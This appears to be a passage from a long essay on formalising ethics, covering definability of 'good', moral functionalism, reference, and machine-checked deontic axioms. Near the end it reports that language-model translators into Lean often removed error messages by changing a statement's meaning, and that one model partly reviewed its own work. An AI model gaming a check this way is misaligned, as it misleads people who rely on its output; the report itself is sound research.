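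Ranking options by the welfare of the worst-off person satisfies the same conditions, but it puts the park first. So the extra information removes the contradiction but doesn't settle which option is better. To choose between the two rules, we must also judge whether a large benefit to Ben can make up for Carla's disappointment. We also need a way to establish that Ann's 9 and Ben's 9 represent the same level of welfare. Exact numbers may be unrealistic, but we can make rough comparisons. Most of us are confident that breaking a leg is worse for Ben than missing a bus is for Ann.

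Sen's reply to Arrow does not help when our choices affect who will exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius assumes that we can compare welfare between people, and he still proves several impossibility theorems about ranking populations by welfare. One of them shows that no transitive ranking satisfies five conditions. First, a population is better than another of the same size if its members are all equally well off and better off than anyone in the other. Second, a slight gain for one person does not outweigh giving sufficiently many other people excellent lives rather than lives barely worth living. Third, it is not worse to make one of the best-off people slightly worse off if this raises sufficiently many worse-off people to the same level. Fourth, for some number of people with bad enough lives, adding them is no better than adding any number of people whose lives are worth living.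 Fifth, adding enough people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of people with terrible lives together with any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The last condition is a cautious way of rejecting what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than any given population of excellent ones. We therefore have to give up one of the five conditions or the transitivity of "better".

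## Whether axioms can fix the meaning of "good"

None of these systems picks out exactly the interpretation its author meant. Better axioms might do so, and two results in logic show what they would need. Nobody expects axioms for "good" to explain "pleasant" or "honest" as well, so we can hold the meanings of all non-value words fixed and ask whether the axioms still allow more than one interpretation of "good".

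### Padoa's method

In 1900 the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described a way to show that axioms leave open what a word applies to. We look for two models of the axioms that contain the same things and interpret every other word the same way, but differ in what that word applies to. The three-person models of Gödel's axioms are an example, because they differ only in which properties are positive.

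Here are two axioms for "good".

- Everything pleasant is good.
- Nothing painful is good.

Suppose there is only a warm bath, which is pleasant, a toothache, which is painful, and a stone, which is neither. The bath is good and the toothache is not, but the axioms hold whether or not the stone is good, so they do not determine "good". They would determine it if we added an axiom that everything is either pleasant or painful. Anything that is not pleasant would then be painful and therefore not good, so the good things would be exactly the pleasant ones. The new axiom does not mention goodness. It fixes the meaning of "good" by ruling out things that are neither pleasant nor painful, and it is false because there are such things, including stones.

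Axioms can fix the meaning of a word even when they don't look like a definition. The lecture slides *Three classical theorems* give the example of "less than" for the real numbers, taking addition and multiplication as already understood. The axioms are that "less than" is a strict linear order, that adding the same number to both sides preserves it, and that multiplying both sides by a number greater than zero preserves it too. Only one relation satisfies these axioms, because they require every nonzero square to be greater than zero, and every real number is either a square or the negative of one. So a is less than b exactly when b − a is a nonzero square.

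The same axioms fail to determine "less than" if we consider only numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are fractions. Swapping √2 and −√2 throughout leaves every sum and product correct, because both numbers have the square 2. These numbers therefore have a second ordering that satisfies all the axioms, in which √2 is less than zero. In general, a swap that preserves the interpretation of every other word in the axioms gives a second interpretation of the word we are trying to define, unless it preserves that word's interpretation too.

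### Beth's theorem

The logician Evert Beth proved in 1953 that if axioms in first-order logic determine a predicate, they also imply an explicit definition of it in the remaining vocabulary. In first-order logic, "every" and "some" range over individuals but not over properties. According to nLab's *Beth definability theorem*, Alfred Tarski had already treated type theory, a stronger logic, in 1935.

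Let T be the axioms and let G stand for "good". Suppose that G applies to the same individuals in any two models of T that have the same individuals and the same interpretation of the non-value words. Then T implies ∀x(G(x) ↔ φ(x)) for some formula φ(x) that does not contain G. In the example of the bath and the toothache, φ(x) is "x is pleasant".

One modern proof uses Craig's interpolation theorem. If A implies B, this theorem provides a statement that follows from A and implies B, and whose non-logical words all occur in both A and B.

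1. Write the axioms out a second time with "good*" in place of "good", and call the copy T*. Finitely many axioms are enough for the proof, so we can treat T and T* as single sentences.
2. Since the axioms determine "good", T and T* together imply that whatever is good is good*.
3. Let a be any individual. Rearranging step 2, "T, and a is good" implies "if T*, then a is good*".
4. These two statements share only the non-value words and the name a. By Craig's theorem, some statement φ(a) in that shared vocabulary follows from "T, and a is good" and implies "if T*, then a is good*".
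5. So T implies that whatever is good satisfies φ. Since "good*" is only another spelling of "good", T also implies that whatever satisfies φ is good.

The result still holds if the axioms contain other value words, such as "ought". As long as the non-value facts determine what is good, "good" can be defined without any value words.

### The open question

So first-order axioms for "good" either leave open which things are good or imply a definition of "good" in non-value terms. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore argued that no such definition could be right. Suppose we define "good" as "pleasant". If Ann enjoys watching Ben's humiliation, we know that her enjoyment is pleasant, but we can still sensibly ask whether it is good. By contrast, nobody who understands the words would ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought that the question would remain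 open for any definition, and he concluded that goodness is simple and indefinable.

Moore allowed that all good things might share some other property, but he denied that "good" meant having that property. He could therefore accept axioms that determine which things are good as discoveries about goodness, but not as giving the word its meaning, the way Hilbert's axioms do for "between". If the axioms did give "good" its meaning, the definition obtained from them by Beth's theorem would be true because of what "good" means, and it would not be an open question whether things that fit the definition are good.

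But a question can seem open to someone who understands all the words in it. A student may know the axioms for "less than" and still wonder whether every real number above zero is a square, because she has yet to work out the answer from facts she knows. A long definition of "good" that was difficult to prove would also leave competent speakers in doubt. Moore's test therefore counts strongly against short definitions such as "pleasant" and only weakly against complicated ones.

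Another reply is that we can't find the definition by reflecting on meanings. People understood "water" long before anybody knew that water is H₂O, because the word referred to whatever stuff was in the rivers. *Good on Twin Earth* develops an account of moral words modelled on words for natural kinds like water. It responds to an argument from the early 1990s by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who revived the open question with a thought experiment. On a distant planet, people use "good" to praise and to guide their choices, as we do, but a different property regulates their use of the word. If they called a different liquid "water", we would say that their word had a different meaning. With "good", it seems more natural to say that they disagree with us about what is good. This suggests that whatever regulates our use of "good" does not by itself fix what it means.

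### Limits of Beth's theorem

Beth's theorem has limits that might seem to offer a way out. As the article *Beth definability* notes, it fails if we consider only finite models. Suppose that the first person in a queue gets a ticket and that, of any two neighbours, exactly one gets a ticket. In every finite queue this determines who gets one: the first person, the third, the fifth and so on. But no first-order formula that uses only "is ahead of" picks out these people in all finite queues, because any such formula loses track of odd and even once the queue is long enough. (Beth's theorem still holds for the axioms as a whole, since they leave a choice in some infinite queues. If there is a stretch with no first or last person, either alternating half of it can get the tickets.)

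If there were only finitely many things to evaluate, axioms might therefore determine "good" without implying any first-order definition. This would not help Moore much, because "in an odd-numbered place" is an ordinary non-value description that only requires a language able to express counting.

Moving to a logic that can talk about properties, as Gödel's does, makes a definition easier to find. Let T(F) be the conjunction of the axioms with the variable F in place of "good". If exactly one property satisfies the axioms, we can define "good" as follows:

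x is good ↔ ∃F(T(F) & F(x))

In words, a thing is good if it has the property that satisfies the axioms. There is no value word on the right-hand side.

### From supervenience to reduction

Some philosophers try to get a definition from a much weaker assumption, that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If one act is wrong and another is not, the acts must also differ in a way we can describe without moral words, such as one of them hurting somebody or breaking a promise. Philosophers say that value *supervenes* on non-value facts. Robinson reports in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan* that Frank Jackson argues from supervenience that moral words describe the world in the same way as other descriptive words.

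The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose we write a complete non-value description of each possible good thing and join these descriptions with "or". By supervenience, anything that fits one of them is good, so necessarily a thing is good if and only if it fits at least one.

Supervenience does not determine what is on the list, though. Suppose that only two features matter, whether an act is kind and whether it is pleasant. These features give four complete descriptions, and the acts that fit each one may be good or not, so "good" can be applied in sixteen ways. Supervenience holds in all sixteen, including the one in which only acts that are both unkind and unpleasant are good. With more features, the list may also be infinitely long, and then no ordinary formula can express it.

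Even a complete list of what is good might not tell us what goodness is. A triangle necessarily has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but having equal sides and having equal angles seem to be different properties. Someone who thinks necessarily equivalent properties are identical will not be persuaded by this example. But that person still has to know what is good before writing the list, so the definition cannot teach anybody what to value.

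### Defining "right" by its role

Jackson and Philip Pettit have a more useful proposal, which starts from what people already believe about right and wrong. In *Moral Functionalism* (2023), they call these beliefs folk morality and divide them into three kinds.

- **Input clauses** lead from non-moral descriptions to moral ones. For example, killing is typically wrong, and inflicting suffering is bad.
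- **Internal role clauses** connect moral words with each other. For example, what is best is always permissible.
- **Output clauses** connect moral beliefs with behaviour. For example, people who believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

They then apply a method that Frank Ramsey and David Lewis developed for the theoretical terms of science. We join all the clauses into one long sentence, replace each moral word with a variable, and put "there are properties such that" in front. A tiny folk morality might become: "There are properties X and Y such that killing typically has X, nothing has both X and Y, and people who believe that an act has X tend to avoid it." This is its Ramsey sentence. An act is wrong if it has the property that takes the place of X. If T contains the whole of folk morality and x₁ replaces "right", the definition is:

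y is right ↔ ∃x₁…∃xₙ(y has x₁ & T(x₁, …, xₙ))

Jackson and Pettit's main argument is that their account explains how people argue about ethics. Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that we should always produce the most happiness, object that it sometimes recommends punishing innocent people (which concerns the input clauses), that it never lets us do less than the best (the internal role clauses), and that nobody could live by it (the output clauses). Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could answer every such objection, they would have nothing left to prove. This describes much moral philosophy well, although a follower of Moore could reply that fitting our considered beliefs is only evidence that a theory is true.

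They answer the complaint that "wrong" keeps its meaning while we argue about which acts are wrong by asking what else could give it that meaning. Intending to use a word as others do is not enough, because other people's use needs an explanation too. If the word stands for a property that only moral words can express, it is hard to see how different speakers, or speakers of English and Croatian, could all have attached their words to the same property.

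The definition works only if a single set of properties satisfies folk morality. With our three people, for example, three interpretations of "positive" satisfy Gödel's axioms, one for each person. If we apply the definition to these axioms, a property counts as positive whenever *some* interpretation that satisfies them makes it positive. Every property that anyone has is then positive, including both honesty and dishonesty. This violates Axiom 1, one of the axioms we used to construct the definition.

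There could also be no properties that satisfy folk morality, since people's moral beliefs conflict. Jackson and Pettit therefore prefer mature folk morality, which is what people would agree on after enough reflection, and they accept properties that come near enough to satisfying it. They compare this to physics, where scientists who split the atom dropped the requirement that atoms be indivisible rather than conclude that there were no atoms.

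Robinson doubts that reflection will produce agreement. In one of his examples, Argle denies that a room has a sofa because its only seat is a divan, while Bargle counts divans as sofas. They apply the word differently, so they don't really disagree. In another, Argle thinks assisted dying is always wrong because human life is sacrosanct, while Bargle thinks it is often right because it respects autonomy and relieves suffering. If each defines "right" by a different set of clauses, they too are using one word for two properties, yet they still seem to disagree. Jackson and Pettit concede that some moral disputes may turn out to be merely verbal, but reply that every theory of moral language has to allow for this.

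Robinson also asks what would happen if people settled on a bogus morality, perhaps because of bad reasoning. We could exclude this by defining mature folk morality as what people *should* come to accept, but that brings a value word back into the definition. To avoid this circularity, we would have to state the rules of good moral reasoning without value words and show that people are already committed to them.

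### The permutation problem

Michael Smith raised a different objection in *The Moral Problem* (1994), using colour words. We believe that orange lies between red and yellow, and that red things look red to normal observers in daylight. Smith argued that removing all the colour words from such platitudes leaves too little to distinguish one colour from another.

Suppose that there are only six colours, arranged in a circle: red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple. Our platitudes are that each colour lies between its two neighbours, and that things of each colour look that colour to normal observers. If we move every word one place round the circle, so that "red" means orange, "orange" means yellow, and so on, all the platitudes are still true. For example, "orange lies between red and yellow" now means that yellow lies between orange and green, which is true. Counting rotations and reversals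 of the circle, there are twelve ways to assign the six words that keep the platitudes true. This is the same problem as with √2 and −√2, because each rearrangement preserves everything the platitudes describe.

Moral words may have the same problem if our platitudes mainly connect them with each other. No act is both right and wrong, and if one thing is better than another, the other is worse. Both statements remain true if we exchange "right" with "wrong" and "better" with "worse". We could try to prevent the exchange with an output clause saying that people tend to do what they believe is right. Plenty of people don't, so we might restrict the clause to *reasonable* people. But "reasonable" is also a value word, so the method replaces it with a variable too. If "right" now stands for being wrong, the clause is still true when "reasonable" stands for being perverse, meaning attracted to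 what one believes is wrong.

The most direct reply is to include examples among the platitudes. Mark Johnston's *How To Speak of The Colors* includes among our core beliefs about canary yellow the belief that some of the things we take as paradigms, such as certain canaries, really are canary yellow. If ripe tomatoes are red, "red" cannot mean orange. Jackson and Pettit's input clauses rule out unintended meanings of moral words in the same way. If killing is typically wrong, "wrong" cannot mean right. Parents teach a child what "wrong" means partly by pointing out wrong acts.

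Johnston also includes the place of canary yellow in the network of similarities and differences among the shades. This network is less regular than a circle of six colours. For instance, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so exchanging "yellow" and "blue" would make some platitudes false. Moral words may have similar irregularities. We plausibly have a stronger duty to avoid doing wrong than to do as much good as possible, and this has no counterpart when "right" and "wrong" are exchanged.

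I think these replies solve the permutation problem as Smith posed it, but they make Robinson's problem worse. Adding enough input clauses keeps "right" from changing places with other words, but two people who disagree about enough of those clauses no longer mean the same thing by "right". So Jackson and Pettit need enough input clauses to exclude every rearrangement, but only ones that Argle and Bargle both accept.

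In response, Smith stopped trying to eliminate all the value words and analysed what is right in terms of what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. "Rational" is still a value word on his account, so the analysis connects the two ideas without defining either in non-value terms.

### Newman's objection

The Ramsey–Lewis method has a more general difficulty. Raatikainen (2020), in *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, argues that the method faces serious technical problems. (The "Canberra Plan" is the programme of collecting platitudes about a subject and looking for whatever satisfies them.) A famous problem of this kind comes from the mathematician Max Newman's criticism of Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that this would leave us knowing almost nothing.

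Some relation puts any three objects in order from first to last, because we can list them in any order and consider the relation of coming earlier on the list. In general, if every set of pairs counts as a relation, then a collection of things has any structure for which it has enough members. The Ramsey sentence of our axioms for "better than" is similarly trivial, because it states only that some relation is transitive and asymmetric.

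Input clauses make the Ramsey sentence of folk morality less trivial. Elie Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, similarly defends Ramsey sentences in science by arguing that the charge of triviality ignores the role of observation. But input clauses restrict a moral theory mainly in the cases we already agree about, just as observation restricts a scientific theory mainly in the cases we can observe.

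Suppose our verdicts settle whether 90 out of 100 acts are right. If every set of acts counts as a property, then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, properties agree with those verdicts, one for each way of dividing the other ten acts into right and not right. Internal role clauses exclude some of these properties, but perhaps not many. We wanted the definition to help us with the ten disputed acts, but it does so only if the other clauses settle them.

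An obvious answer is that only some sets of acts correspond to genuine properties. Newman anticipated this answer and thought, in a passage that *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* quotes, that it replaced a "fairly safe" distinction between real and fictitious relations with a "much less tenable" one between important and trivial relations. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) suggests instead that structural knowledge concerns the structure of the relations between objects but not their identity, which would make it far from trivial. This helps little here, because anyone who wants to know what is good needs to know which property goodness is.

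### Putnam's argument

So far we have held the meanings of the non-value words constant. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, argues that nothing in a theory fixes those meanings either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* presents his argument, Putnam starts with an ideal theory that passes every test we could think of. He assumes that the theory is consistent and can be written in first-order logic, that the world is infinite, and that the theory implies that the world is infinite.

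1. Every consistent first-order theory has a model, so the ideal theory has one.
2. By a theorem of Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem, it also has a model with exactly as many members as there are things in the world.
3. We can pair each member of that model with a different thing in the world and interpret the theory's words accordingly. Under this interpretation the theory is true of the world.

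If any interpretation that makes the theory true is as good as any other, then an ideal theory cannot be false. Realists usually believe that such a theory could be false, because the world might differ from our best account of it.

Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) gives a simpler version of the argument, which Iseda's *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (1997) illustrates with a model of three words and five individuals. We can use three people instead, Ann, Ben and Carla, of whom only Ann is a doctor. If we reinterpret "Ann" to refer to Ben, "Ben" to Carla and "Carla" to Ann, and "doctor" to apply only to Ben, then "Ann is a doctor" is still true, because "Ann" now refers to Ben and "doctor" now applies to him. If we shift every other word in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value. So even a complete list of true sentences could not determine what its words refer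 to.

This argument applies equally to "cat", and most of us are confident that "cat" refers to cats, so it gives no special reason to doubt that "good" has a definite meaning. It does show that something besides the truth of our sentences must fix what words refer to, and the same thing may fix what moral words refer to.

One proposal is that causation fixes what words refer to, so "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam replies that this proposal just adds another sentence to the theory, and that we can reinterpret "cause" like any other word.

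### Lewis on eligible meanings

Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), accepts that the argument would succeed if an interpretation only had to make our theory true, but he holds that it must also assign *eligible* meanings to our words. "Cat" refers to cats because cats resemble each other in ways that matter to how the world works, whereas the members of a group we get by shifting everything round usually do not. Adding "reference favours eligible properties" to our theory would not help, since we could reinterpret that sentence too. Lewis claims instead that eligibility restricts reference whether or not anybody believes it does.

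The idea comes from Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), which treats properties as classes. Being a donkey, for example, is the class of all donkeys, including merely possible ones. Every class counts as a property, as in Newman's objection, so there are far more properties than anyone needs, but Lewis thinks only a small minority are natural. As *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains, a property's degree of naturalness depends on the length of its shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, which might include having a certain mass or charge. The best interpretation of a language best balances the naturalness of the properties it assigns to words against fit with what speakers say and do. Williams (2007) argues that the proposal follows from ideas we have independent reasons to accept, and so is not ad hoc, but that it has severe limitations.

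Eligibility does not rule out every unintended interpretation of value predicates. "Worse than" is as natural as "better than", because we can define either by reversing the other, so eligibility cannot distinguish them. Being true of Ben is also no less natural than being true of Ann, so eligibility does not exclude the model of Gödel's axioms in which the dishonest man is Godlike. We still need judgements about particular cases to settle both.

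Eligibility may also favour the wrong moral theories. Suppose that "produces the most pleasure" has a shorter definition in physical terms than the mixture of pleasure, promises and fairness that fits our judgements slightly better. Its greater eligibility could then outweigh its worse fit, so that "right" would mean "produces the most pleasure". But the length of a definition of pleasure in terms of mass and charge seems irrelevant to whether Ann may break her promise to Ben.

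Someone who believes in objective value could avoid this by claiming that goodness is one of the basic, highly eligible properties. Dunaway, in a dissertation on metaphysical fundamentality, applies that notion to Moore's view among others, though he makes his conclusions conditional on the notion being legitimate. If goodness is eligible, the axioms need not fix the meaning of "good" on their own. They only have to fit goodness closely enough for its eligibility to make it the property the word refers to. Philosophers call such properties "reference magnets". They would also explain how people on a distant planet could disagree with us about what is good, since their word and ours could refer to the same property even if we applied them to different things.

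A magnet would give "good" a definite meaning, but we might still not know what is good. Suppose two interpretations fitted all our considered judgements equally well and only one was eligible. We would mean the eligible one, but we would have no obvious way to find out which it was.

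## What provers and model finders can check

Much of what we know about Gödel's axioms comes from computer programs. One program derived the contradiction in his manuscript, and others found that two of Anderson's axioms were redundant. Most of these programs work in higher-order logic, which can express statements about individuals, their properties and properties of those properties, but has no symbols for "necessarily" or "ought". Someone has to translate these words into higher-order logic before using the programs.

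### Translating "necessarily" and "ought"

The translation replaces statements about what is necessary with statements about worlds. "It is raining" becomes a function that assigns true or false to each world. Kirchner and colleagues translate "necessarily" as

λφ. λw. ∀v (Rwv → φv)

Here Rwv means that world v is accessible from world w, and each λ marks an input. Given a statement φ and a world w, the function returns "true" if φ is true at every world accessible from w. For example, the function returns "false" for "it is raining" at both the rainy and the dry world of the earlier model. The translation uses only ordinary logical vocabulary, so existing programs can work with it. Logicians call this a shallow embedding because it reuses the "not", "and" and "every" of higher-order logic. A deep embedding instead represents each formula as an object and works out its truth value piece by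 piece.

If Rwv means that v is ideal relative to w, the same function expresses "ought" in standard deontic logic. Carmo and Jones's logic, which distinguishes ideal from actual obligations, needs something more complicated. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) uses a function that takes a set of worlds, representing some circumstances, and returns the sets of worlds that are obligatory in those circumstances. One axiom excludes the empty set from the sets returned, so nothing impossible is obligatory.

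An embedding is faithful if the translation of a formula is provable exactly when the original is. Without this guarantee, a program may prove what Kirchner and colleagues call artefactual theorems, which hold in the chosen models but do not follow from the original axioms. They avoid these by proving the original logic's axioms and rules within the embedding, then using only those axioms and rules in later proofs.

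*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a method built on such embeddings. LogiKEy has three layers: a logic, a moral or legal theory written in that logic, and examples to test the theory on. If an example gives the wrong result, we can change the theory or the logic. For instance, if Chisholm's story about the neighbours is contradictory in standard deontic logic, we can switch to Carmo and Jones's logic and keep using the same programs.

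### Proofs, countermodels and silence

Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs people write in it. Its kernel, a small trusted core, accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. Its Sledgehammer tool sends a conjecture to other provers and tries to rebuild any proof they report in a form the kernel can check.

Sledgehammer sometimes fails to rebuild a proof that other provers report. Benzmüller and Scott give the example of Cantor's theorem, which implies that no function from the members of a set to its subsets reaches every subset. Several provers reported a proof, but Sledgehammer could not rebuild it, so a person had to write one.

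Nitpick, a model finder included with Isabelle, searches for finite models and countermodels. Benzmüller and Scott demonstrate it on a false variant of Cantor's theorem. The theorem is that no function maps a set onto the set of its subsets, and they replaced the set of subsets with an arbitrary set. Nitpick returned a countermodel in which each set has one member. When they restricted the search to functions from a two-member set to a three-member set, it found none, because such a function can reach at most two of the three members. A search that finds no countermodel is therefore evidence only about the sizes searched.

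Isabelle's kernel does not check Nitpick's models, but we can write a model out in Isabelle and prove that the axioms are true in it. Benzmüller did this with the rainy and dry worlds, which began as a Nitpick countermodel. He also warns that users must configure Nitpick to respect the theory's axioms, since a countermodel that violates them does not show that a conjecture fails to follow from them.

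### The order of the checks

For a new set of axioms, a sensible order is as follows.

1. **Look for a model.** A model shows that the axioms are consistent. Benzmüller (2022), in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, recounts that Nitpick found one for Scott's version of the axioms but none for Gödel's.
2. **Try to derive a contradiction.** The missing model suggested trying this with Gödel's axioms, and the prover Leo-II succeeded.
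3. **Try to derive known absurdities.** These include the theorems that whatever is true is necessary and that whatever is true ought to be. Mally's axioms pass the first check, because they have a model in which "ought" adds nothing, but they fail this one.
4. **Drop axioms one at a time.** If a theorem is still provable, it did not need the axiom we dropped. The same procedure shows which axioms an absurd theorem depends on.
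5. **Inspect the models.** Nitpick often returns a model with one individual and one or two worlds. Such a model shows that the axioms are consistent, but perhaps not that they allow for somebody who breaks a promise. To find out, we can add a broken promise as a condition and search again.

### When both tools find nothing

Without Gödel's footnote, Benzmüller and Scott's provers failed to show that a Godlike being is possible, and Nitpick found no countermodel. Odifreddi and Gomes described this as a failure of the provers, and Benzmüller admits that his paper with Scott encouraged that reading.

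The infinite model described earlier shows that no proof exists, so giving the provers more time would not have helped. More time would not have helped Nitpick either, because it searches only finite structures and every countermodel has infinitely many individuals or infinitely many worlds.

Nitpick also finds no countermodel to Cantor's theorem, but in that case none exists. If the provers had failed there too, the two cases would have looked the same. No program could remove this difficulty entirely, because higher-order logic is undecidable, meaning no program can determine for every statement whether it is provable. Benzmüller settled the question about Gödel's axioms by constructing the infinite model himself, using an ultrafilter from Isabelle's library. The kernel then checked that the axioms are true in that model and the theorem is false.

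### Gewirth's argument for rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept his Principle of Generic Consistency, which states that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. In outline, the argument is:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
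4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. The same is true of every other agent.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, formalised this argument in Carmo and Jones's logic. The argument relies on the word "I", so they added contexts that specify who is speaking. By their definition, an agent has a right to something if it ought to be that nobody interferes with the agent's having it. Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second.

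To make the argument valid, they had to add three premises.

- **Goodness:** if something is possible, then it ought to be the case, given that it is good for some agent from every speaker's point of view.
- **Interference:** somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it is not actually possible.
- **Ability:** if something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. This replaces Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think it is closer to what Gewirth wrote.

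We use the premise about goodness to infer what ought to be from what agents value. Anyone who doubts that rights can follow from the fact that people have purposes can now reject that specific premise.

The premise about interference is too strong. It correctly implies that if Ben prevents Ann from getting to work, she cannot get there. But it also implies the converse, that if Ann cannot get to work, somebody is interfering, even when the cause is an avalanche. It also implies that somebody is interfering with seven's being even, since seven cannot be even. We cannot drop the converse without breaking the proof, which replaces "I can have freedom and well-being" with "nobody interferes with my freedom and well-being" inside an obligation and relies on the two being equivalent.

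Nitpick found a model of all the axioms with one individual and two worlds, so the axioms are consistent. Because the model has only one individual, it does not show that the axioms allow one person to violate another's rights. Nitpick also found countermodels to two collapses, that whatever is true ought to be true and that whatever is true is necessary. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller present these two tests before they introduce Gewirth's axioms, so the tests show only that the underlying logic does not imply either collapse.

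### Kant's formula of universal law

Immanuel Kant held that we should act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) added as an axiom a version of this requirement to Carmo and Jones's logic. Singh evaluates maxims, which consist of circumstances, an act and a goal, such as "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan to get some easy money".

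- Someone **wills** a maxim if, at every world where the circumstances hold, that person performs the act.
- A maxim is **effective** if its goal is achieved exactly when the person wills it.
- A maxim is **not universalisable** if, when everyone wills it, it is not effective.

The axiom states that a well-formed maxim is prohibited if it is not universalisable. Singh added "well-formed" after finding that the axiom was inconsistent without it. The condition is meant to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast".

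Nitpick confirmed that the axiom does not follow from the underlying logic and is consistent with it. Isabelle accepted proofs that lying is prohibited, that joking is permissible, and that it is permissible to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Singh also devised eight tests, one of which checks that obligations never contradict each other. The system passed all eight, while an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two and the underlying logic passed none.

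But the formula for "well-formed" does not express what Singh meant by it. It requires the material conditionals "if the circumstances hold, the person performs the act" and "if the circumstances hold, the goal is achieved" to be false at every world. A maxim is therefore well-formed for a person only if, at every world, the circumstances hold, the person does not perform the act, and the goal is not achieved.

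Suppose that "when short of cash, work overtime to earn some money" is well-formed for Ann in this sense.

1. At every world, Ann is short of cash and does not work overtime. She therefore does not will the maxim.
2. Since Ann does not will it, "everyone wills it" is false at every world.
3. "If everyone wills it, it is not effective" is therefore true at every world, simply because its first part is false. The maxim counts as not universalisable.
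4. By the axiom, the maxim is prohibited for Ann.

The same reasoning applies to every well-formed maxim, so the axiom prohibits them all. Singh's published proof that lying is prohibited confirms this. It lists the assumptions each step uses, and they do not include the definition of lying or the assumption that people stop believing a statement once everyone lies about it.

The proof that joking is permissible also assumes that the maxim is well-formed, so the axiom implies that joking is prohibited too. If nothing can be both prohibited and permissible, the assumptions of this proof contradict the axiom, and anything follows from a contradiction. The proof about the murderer has the same problem.

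Nitpick's check could not reveal this, because it covered the axioms but not the additional assumptions of each proof. Searching for a model of the axioms and those assumptions together would have warned of a problem. The eight tests did not reveal it either, because none of them requires the system to permit anything, although three require it to prohibit something.

The likely repair is to require only that the circumstances hold without the goal at some world, and that they hold without the act at some world, possibly a different one. We would then have to check again whether the axiom is consistent and the proofs still work. The repaired axiom would still face an objection that Singh discusses. The maxim "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy ..." seems to pass Kant's test, because few people have that name. Singh leaves open how to decide which circumstances belong in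 a maxim.

### Translation by language models

Singh wrote these formulas by hand. Language models can now write them too, and most measurements of how well they do this come from mathematics. In the proof assistant Lean, a formula compiles if it is grammatical and uses each symbol correctly, even if it leaves out a condition from the original statement.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had eight systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored it at least nine out of ten for faithfulness. The best system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could revise its translations after seeing Lean's error messages. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled but only 57.7% were accepted. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 translations that compiled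 but were rejected were wrong, almost a quarter of all 227 statements. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compiling. But a system can remove an error message by changing what the statement means, and nearly half of that improvement consisted of translations that failed the faithfulness test.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and the same share of those by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own translations when it had one attempt and no tools. A further review classified only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejected translations as wrong, so most of these rejections seem to be GPT-5.2's mistakes. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly judging its own work, and the review did not look for mistakes among the accepted translations.

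Judging a translation is itself difficult. One method is to translate the formula back into English and compare it with the original, but *FormalRx* (2026) points out that the back-translation can hide the error. *Sage* (2026) compared an automated judge with three human annotators on 45 translations chosen to include difficult cases, and the judge agreed with the majority of annotators on 71.1%. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) emphasises that the judgement depends on context beyond the statement itself. Singh's axiom, for example, looks right until we read the definition of "well-formed".

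In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) used LogiKEy to test language models on 103 arguments, 47 of them typical of bioethics. In one, a patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The conclusion is that you ought to give the treatment, and the explanation is that the refusal does not express an autonomous decision. A language model translated each argument into logic, and Isabelle checked whether the conclusion followed. If it did not, the model could revise the explanation up to three times. The best result was 77.67%, for GPT-4o with standard deontic logic. GPT-4o is much older than the best models in the Lean study, so newer models might do better.

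The procedure also checks that the premises do not contradict each other, a step missing from Singh's proof about joking. But the success rate measures only how often the conclusion follows from the formulas, which may not match the English. A worse logic could even raise the rate, since Mally's axioms would let "you give the treatment" prove that you ought to give it.

In his August 2026 paper on modal collapse, Benzmüller declares that Anthropic's language model Claude helped him prepare the paper, in particular its formalisation in Isabelle, and that he reviewed every formal claim. Isabelle's kernel accepted 125 of the formalisation's 170 statements as theorems. Another 28 rest on countermodels that Nitpick found, 16 on models it found that show consistency, and one on a limited search that found no model.

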